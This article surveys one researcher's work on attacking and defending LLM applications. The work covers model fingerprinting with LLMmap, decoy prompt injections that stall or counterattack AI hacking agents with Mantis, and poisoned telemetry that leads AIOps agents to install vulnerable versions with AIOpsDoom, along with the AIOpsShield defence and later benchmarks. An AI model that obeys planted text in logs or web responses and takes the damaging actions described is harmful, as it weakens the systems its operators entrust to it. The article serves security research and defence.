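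The four models from the original test are now old, and newer ones seem to resist injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on agents running 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, but success rates were only 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 91%, because an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and met conditions on concealing it. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability.

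*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that injections succeeded more often when they tampered with the user's task instead of replacing it. Without a defence, these injections succeeded 11% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23% on DeepSeek V3.1. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, lowered these rates only to 8% and 22%. Such injections do not need to tell the model to ignore its instructions, so lists of known phrases are even less useful against them.

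### Identifying the model behind an application

A learned trigger works best on the model it was made for, but developers often don't disclose which LLM their application uses. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) presented a tool that identifies the model by asking the application a few questions. They named it after Nmap, a program that can identify a remote computer's operating system from its responses to unusual network messages. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025. Pasquini was at RSAC Labs by then, but according to a footnote, he did the work at George Mason.

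Asking a model its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Few of the models gave the right name, and some gave a wrong one. OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT, and Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4. The researchers think this usually happens because developers train their models on the output of other models. A developer can also put a false name in the system prompt, the instructions that an application gives its model. Wrong answers are still useful if they are consistent. The larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so the question helps to distinguish it from Phi-3-mini.

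A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever system prompt and randomness setting the developer chooses. Some of the best questions asked who had created the model. Others were simple moral questions or harmful requests, which models refuse in different words. Text that mixes several languages also helped. The researchers collected about 50 candidates and used a simple search to pick eight that worked well together. A question that reveals little by itself can still be worth including if it separates two models that the other questions can't tell apart.

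The answers vary too much to look up in a table, so a small neural network classifies them. An existing language model first turns each question and answer into a list of numbers. The network then combines the eight lists and picks one of 42 models. To train it, the researchers simulated applications by running each model in 75 configurations, varying the system prompt, the randomness and the way the application built its prompts, and recorded the answers. None of the test settings, including the individual system prompts, appeared in the training data.

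LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. It was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused mainly with Smaug, another company's modified version of the same model.

A classifier that can identify only 42 models soon goes out of date, so the researchers also built an open version. It turns a model's answers into a signature and finds the closest match in a database. They trained it on pairs of answer sets so that the signatures would be similar only when both sets came from the same model. Users can add a new LLM by recording its signature, without retraining the network. The open version was right 91% of the time on models used in training and 81% of the time on models that the researchers had left out of training and later added to the database. The 81% figure is the better guide to everyday use because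 new models come out all the time.

An attacker can use LLMmap as the first step towards a tailored injection. The researchers demonstrated this on their own copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chatbot. LLMmap correctly identified the model as a version of Phi-3-mini, and they then used a downloaded copy of the model to make a Neural Exec trigger. When they planted the injection in a simulated web page, the chatbot recommended a made-up cryptocurrency. Until then, they had sent the application only LLMmap's eight questions and had done everything else offline.

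Companies can use the tool to test their own applications for this weakness. Auditors also need to identify models, because a company that sells access to an LLM can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that such swaps also invalidate benchmarks and make research harder to reproduce. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, to check whether they supplied the models they advertised.

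### Hiding and faking a model's identity

An application's owner can resist identification by filtering the answers. Pasquini and colleagues tested a filter that caught any answer containing the model's name, its maker's name or a typical refusal, and replaced it with a fixed sentence or another model's reply. LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, and it fell most when the replacement came from another model. But the filter also replaces some legitimate answers, and an attacker can switch to questions it doesn't cover. When the researchers did so, LLMmap regained most of its accuracy. Even with 30 random everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding a synonym, it reached about 90%. No filter can block requests like these without making the application useless, so the researchers concluded that identification is probably unavoidable.

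Later work has found more ways to defeat LLMmap. The 2024 paper dealt with an owner who wants to keep the model secret, whereas a dishonest seller wants to pass one model off as another. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a seller who trains a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. The attack is aimed at other identification methods, but the same idea threatens LLMmap. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), models that took over a conversation picked up the fingerprint of the model that had started it, so a seller could answer the first messages with the real model and then switch to a cheaper one. LLMmap assumes that earlier messages do not affect later answers, which an auditor can partly ensure by asking each question in a new conversation.

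Small differences between models are another problem. Sellers can save money by substituting a quantized model, which stores its parameters less precisely but behaves much like the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that fingerprinting misses such substitutes and proposes a statistical test instead. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on the related problem of tracing modified models back to their originals. The correct original ranked first in only 5 of 22 cases and among the top three in 11. This suggests that LLMmap is a poor choice for tracing where a model came from. The result does not contradict the 95%, since LLMmap was designed to recognize specific versions, and Pasquini and his co-authors had expected heavy modification to defeat it.

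### Turning injection against the attacker

An LLM agent that breaks into computers has to read its target's responses to choose its next command, so the target can use those responses to inject prompts into the agent. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used this to build Mantis, an open-source defence. Their threat model assumes that the attacking agent knows only the target's network address. It also assumes that the defender does not know which agent or LLM is attacking, or which of the computer's real services has a flaw.

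Mantis runs decoys next to the real services, including a file server that lets anyone in and a web login page with an obvious database flaw. Such weaknesses are common in public hacking exercises, which LLMs have probably seen in training, so agents tend to try them early. Mantis sends its injection only after the agent has broken into a decoy. By then the defender can reasonably assume that the visitor is hostile, and the researchers found that agents were also easier to steer once they had made some progress. Injections that looked like the next step of the break-in worked better than orders to ignore earlier instructions. Mantis hides the injected text from human visitors.

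The defender chooses in advance what the injection should achieve. The milder option stalls the agent by sending it to search for valuable files in a fake file system that generates new folders for as long as the agent keeps looking. In the tests, agents that entered it never turned back. The defender can also fill each folder with thousands of entries, which makes every step more expensive because LLM providers charge by the amount of text. The more aggressive option gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

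The researchers tested Mantis against three publicly available hacking agents running on GPT-4o and, for two of the agents, also on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three training machines from HackTheBox, which rates them "very easy". Each combination of agent, model and machine ran ten times. The agents broke in on 134 of 150 attempts without Mantis and on less than 3% of attempts with it. A defense counted as successful only if the attack failed and the stalling or counterattack worked. The paper reports a success rate of 95.4% by this measure, though its individual results average just under 95%. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent could not exploit the web decoy and moved on to a real service.

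Pasquini and his co-authors argue that easy targets are the hardest case for Mantis, because the agent needs so little time to find the real flaw. They also had little choice but to use easy targets, because the best agent failed every time on two harder machines even without Mantis, so a successful defence there would have shown little. The test therefore provides little evidence of how Mantis would perform against a more capable agent that checks several services at once or is suspicious of easy ones. None of the agents were told to look out for decoys.

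Striking back raises legal and ethical problems. Breaking into someone else's computer is generally a crime, even in response to an attack, and attackers often work from hijacked machines, so a counterattack could hit another victim. It may also achieve little, since a careful attacker can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where there is little to take over. The researchers acknowledged the legal and ethical concerns in general terms and kept their own experiments on isolated machines. They presented stalling as the more widely usable option because it never touches the attacker's computer and also works against a sandboxed agent.

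They also accepted that attackers who know about Mantis can tell their agents to avoid its decoys or filter out its injections. They argued that this would often require a person to supervise the agent, making attacks slower and more expensive. This argument was reasonable in 2024, but it weakens if agents learn to resist injections without supervision.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, provide evidence for both sides. They showed that a malicious web server could hijack an AI hacking tool and potentially gain access to the machine running it, much as Mantis does. They then added several layers of protection to the tool. They meant to protect legitimate security testers, but criminals can add the same layers to their own agents.

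GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also long out of date, and the low success rates in the 2026 competition suggest that Mantis would do worse against current models. It is hard to say how much worse, because the competitors had to get agents to do something harmful, whereas Mantis presents an agent with what looks like progress towards its goal. A decoy can also do this again each time the agent returns.

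## RSAC Labs, agents that run IT systems, and the move to Cracken, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Pasquini joined RSAC Labs, the research group of RSAC, the company that runs the RSA Conference, a large annual event for the security industry. His main work there concerned LLM agents that manage IT systems. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that an outsider can trick such agents into weakening the systems they are supposed to repair. The paper came out as a preprint in August 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

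Ateniese and Kornaropoulos were at George Mason. The other three authors, Omer Akgul, Athanasios Theocharis and Petros Efstathopoulos, worked at RSAC Labs. Akgul had co-written a paper on an inconspicuous way to bias LLM responses, and Efstathopoulos also worked on the attack on Apple's model. The attacker here plants text for the defender's agent to read, which reverses the roles in Mantis.

AIOps is the use of AI to diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. In an interview for CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini traced the term to 2016, when it mainly meant software that detects unusual behaviour. LLM agents are now starting to do the work of the engineers who get called when a service such as an online shop goes down. An alert, a user's complaint or a schedule starts the agent. It reads the system's telemetry (its logs, metrics and traces), looks for the cause of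 the fault, and either recommends a repair or carries it out. Pasquini said he chose to study these agents because of their power. They can install software and reroute network traffic, so an attacker who controls one can do much more harm than one who manipulates a chatbot.

### How outsiders can write in a log

Earlier research on AIOps agents assumed that telemetry was trustworthy, much as work on federated learning had often assumed a semi-honest server. But much telemetry records what users do, and systems log errors in particular detail because engineers need to investigate them. If someone tries to follow a user who does not exist, the log may include the name they typed. If someone requests a missing page, the log may include the page's address and a description of the visitor's browser, both of which the visitor can choose. An outsider can therefore add text to the log without breaking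 into the system.

In the paper's threat model, the attacker can use only the application's public interface and doesn't know which inputs the system logs, which agent it uses or which LLM the agent runs on. Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack in a program called AIOpsDoom, which maps the application's public functions and sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in many places. Every 100 requests left about 5 tainted entries in one test application's telemetry and about 75 in another's. A burst of the resulting errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent.

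### A false fix instead of an order

The researchers first tried ordinary prompt injections, which according to Pasquini almost never worked. They then wrote text that appeared to help the agent with its task by giving a plausible cause for the errors and recommending a repair, such as returning to an older version of a program. That version has a known security flaw, and once the agent installs it, the attacker can exploit the flaw.

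Developers train models to resist orders that conflict with the agent's instructions, such as an order to drop the task. A false repair fits those instructions, because the agent is looking for a repair.

Pasquini and his co-authors call this adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Pasquini's example in the interview was a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward by collecting dust, so it keeps putting the same dust back on the floor and collecting it again. In the adversarial version, the attacker creates the shortcut. The analogy is loose, because the agents in the experiments did not receive a reward for adopting the false fix.

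Agents sometimes made the false fix more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and included it in its diagnosis, although the attacker had not supplied it. A human reviewer would then see a harmful recommendation supported by correct details about the company's system.

### What the trials measured

The experiments used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark with working copies of realistic applications. The researchers tested two agents, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1. The agents managed a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. The attacker had three goals: to make the agent add a malicious software source, downgrade a program to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, 180 trials in total.

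The paper gives an overall success rate of 90%, though its breakdown of failures lists 20, which would make the rate 88.9%. The attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4o and 84% on GPT-4.1. Against Flash with GPT-4.1, the strongest combination, it succeeded in 37 of 45 trials (82.2%). The hotel site was the hardest application to attack, also at 82%, because the attacker could insert text only into records of web addresses, where the encoding garbled it. When the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on a schedule, with no alert to suggest a problem, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials.

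A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the repair that the attacker wanted, so the 90% measures harmful recommendations, not completed break-ins. Another LLM judged the trials, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The applications had no real fault, so the agent saw only the errors that the attack had caused. In a real outage, it would have to weigh the false explanation against evidence of the true one.

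The agents were also research systems, and commercial products might behave differently. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) brought the work to a wide audience within weeks, describing it as an "input integrity attack". One reader commented that a test on commercial platforms would be more interesting, because telemetry is usually processed before use.

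For comparison, the researchers ran ten ordinary injections three times each on the easiest setup, the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o. None succeeded. The agent recognized the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. But these injections were crude. Several resembled the stories people tell chatbots to get around their safety rules, and the researchers did not try the machine-made triggers from Neural Exec. The comparison shows that a plausible fix works better than a crude order, but not that it works better than the best injections.

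Two existing detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, flagged none of the false fixes. A third, DataSentinel, flagged only 15%, although it had done well against Neural Exec.

### Tests on newer models

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with much stronger models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the models of late 2026. The closest test is *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026), which placed harmful commands in cloud logs and asked eight models to investigate and fix problems. Each model faced each of 32 attacks five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

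| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% |

These rates are not directly comparable with Pasquini's. Shah put the text straight into the logs, and the first column includes only word-for-word copies of the planted command, whereas Pasquini and colleagues counted any proposal with the same meaning. Still, the results suggest that some newer models would resist AIOpsDoom much better than GPT-4o did, though they would not necessarily be safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but in 19% of trials it issued a different dangerous one, which it never did when the logs were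 harmless.

*LogJack* also supports Pasquini's explanation of why the attack works. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted one obvious override but always followed a command that looked like part of the company's standard procedure. Detectors from Microsoft and Google missed almost all of the planted text in the logs, although they caught the same text on its own. Instructing the models to report findings without making repairs was more effective. With that instruction, every model except Llama issued the planted command in 2% of trials or fewer, while Llama still issued it in 30%.

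Pasquini and his co-authors expected their attack to carry over to LLMs that help security teams analyse logs. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a similar attack in that setting, though only on GPT-4o-mini. Explicit instructions never made the model classify malicious activity as harmless, but text that falsely claimed to come from the security team did 68% of the time when there was no defence.

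### AIOpsShield

Prompt injection has no general solution, partly because most LLM applications need text that an attacker might have written, as when a program summarizes web pages. Pasquini and his co-authors argue that AIOps is easier to defend because an application produces a limited range of log entries, most entries have a fixed structure, and an agent can usually find a fault without knowing exactly what a user typed. Their defence, AIOpsShield, therefore removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry.

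Before the agent goes into service, the defender has to find out which telemetry fields outsiders can write to. AIOpsShield runs AIOpsDoom's tools against the application with a harmless marker word in place of the attacker's text, then searches all the telemetry for the marker. An attacker could also put text in any field that contains it. The defender can add public functions that the automatic search missed.

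AIOpsShield then builds a template for each kind of entry it found. For loosely structured log messages, an LLM writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. AIOpsShield gives the LLM five versions of each message, with different random text in place of the marker, so that the pattern also matches text that looks nothing like the marker. A program checks the pattern, and the LLM rewrites it if it fails. For strictly structured entries, the program can derive the template directly from the format. The LLM also gives each field a name, such as "username", and AIOpsShield marks the fields that contained the marker as untrusted.

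Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each piece of telemetry with the templates and replaces the untrusted fields with labels. If an attacker tries to log in with a paragraph of false advice as the username, the agent reads only that the login failed for "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused a hundred errors. The original telemetry stays unchanged for human operators.

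The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. However, the attacks used the same tools that had found the untrusted fields during setup. The result therefore shows that the replacement works on fields already found, but gives little idea of how many a more inventive attacker could find. The researchers reply that defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code, while most attackers can't.

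AIOpsShield has other limits. A template may fail on unusual input, so the researchers recommend that a person check the templates. Some telemetry may have no structure that a template can capture. An update that adds new log messages would presumably require repeating the setup. The defence also covers only telemetry, so it does not help if an attacker adds a malicious tool to the agent's toolbox or tampers with something else the agent reads.

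The researchers tested whether removing this text makes agents less effective by running Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, three times each, without an attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. A difference of one run means little, but the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance. The tasks involved only two kinds of fault, neither caused by what a visitor typed, and the agent failed five of the tasks in every run, with or without the defence. When an unusual request crashes a program, the text of that request may be the best clue, and AIOpsShield would hide it.

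Later papers have cited the work but do not seem to have retested the defence. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite the attack in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* as evidence that manipulated telemetry can steer AIOps agents. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) single out AIOpsDoom in their survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, as a direct test of telemetry manipulation in an area where much of the security evidence comes from general-purpose agents. They recommend checking whether logs, metrics and traces agree, and requiring every change to pass an approval step that the model cannot bypass. These measures could limit the damage if AIOpsShield missed a telemetry field.

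Other researchers have proposed different ways to separate outsiders' text from the rest. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) redesigns telemetry so that the main record contains only structured facts, with free text stored elsewhere. All 50 injection attempts on each version of the system failed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends still showing the model outsiders' text, but shortened and clearly marked as data. This preserves clues that AIOpsShield removes, but is probably less secure. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking fields as untrusted lowered the average success rate of injections only from 26.6% to 17.3%.

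### Advice to companies

In the CyberWire interview, published on 1 November 2025, Pasquini said the underlying mistake was to trust input that ordinary users can influence. He recommended cleaning that input before the LLM reads it, running agents in a sandbox that limits what they can do, and having a human confirm any high-stakes operation. He said he was most surprised that none of the earlier research he read on AIOps agents considered that someone might manipulate them. He argued that developers should design these systems for security first and think about cost and speed afterwards.

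He and Laura Koetzle, RSAC's head of community research, later wrote *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* for RSAC's website. They present AIOpsShield to security executives as a new use of the old rule that software should sanitize all untrusted input. They stress that the detectors are not broken, since nobody had trained them on this kind of attack. They write that the attacks "worked" 100% of the time against two detectors and 85% of the time against DataSentinel, but these figures are the shares of false fixes that the detectors missed. The article's overall success rate of 89.2% matches the one that the news site DigiconAsia reported for tests on only two applications, so it probably comes from an earlier version of the study.

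Human confirmation is probably the least reliable of these measures, because the attackers design the false fix to look reasonable to a person too. According to the paper, the details an agent adds may also help the fix get past a reviewer. Restricting what the agent can do works even if nobody notices the attack.

Pasquini does not discuss wider AI risk or governance in the interview or the article. The paper comes closest, where he and his co-authors defend publishing AIOpsDoom and AIOpsShield as open-source tools. They acknowledge that criminals could misuse the attack tool, but argue that secrecy would mostly hurt organizations with few security staff, which have the most to gain from a defence that is easy to set up. They also hope to influence how companies build these agents while the technology is still new.

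### Cracken

Pasquini left RSAC Labs for Cracken some time between November 2025, when CyberWire introduced him as a principal researcher at the lab, and June 2026. His article with Koetzle gives his title as Head of Artificial Intelligence at Cracken but describes work from RSAC Labs, and he does not seem to have published any research from Cracken yet.

Cracken is a San Francisco company that uses AI for offensive security: attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cracken opens self-serve access to its AI-powered offensive cybersecurity platform*, Cracken's software looks for ways to combine weaknesses across an organization, which tests of individual components can miss. The software was available only under contract until August 2026, when the company opened a version to anyone, starting at $199 a month,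 for finding and fixing weaknesses. Only corporate clients can use its most aggressive tools, which include Cracken Red, an AI model that the company describes as unrestricted.

Cracken says its platform stays within an agreed target, asks for approval before doing anything irreversible and logs every action. The approval step matches the advice Pasquini gave at RSAC Labs, but there is no public evidence that he designed it or worked on any particular Cracken product.
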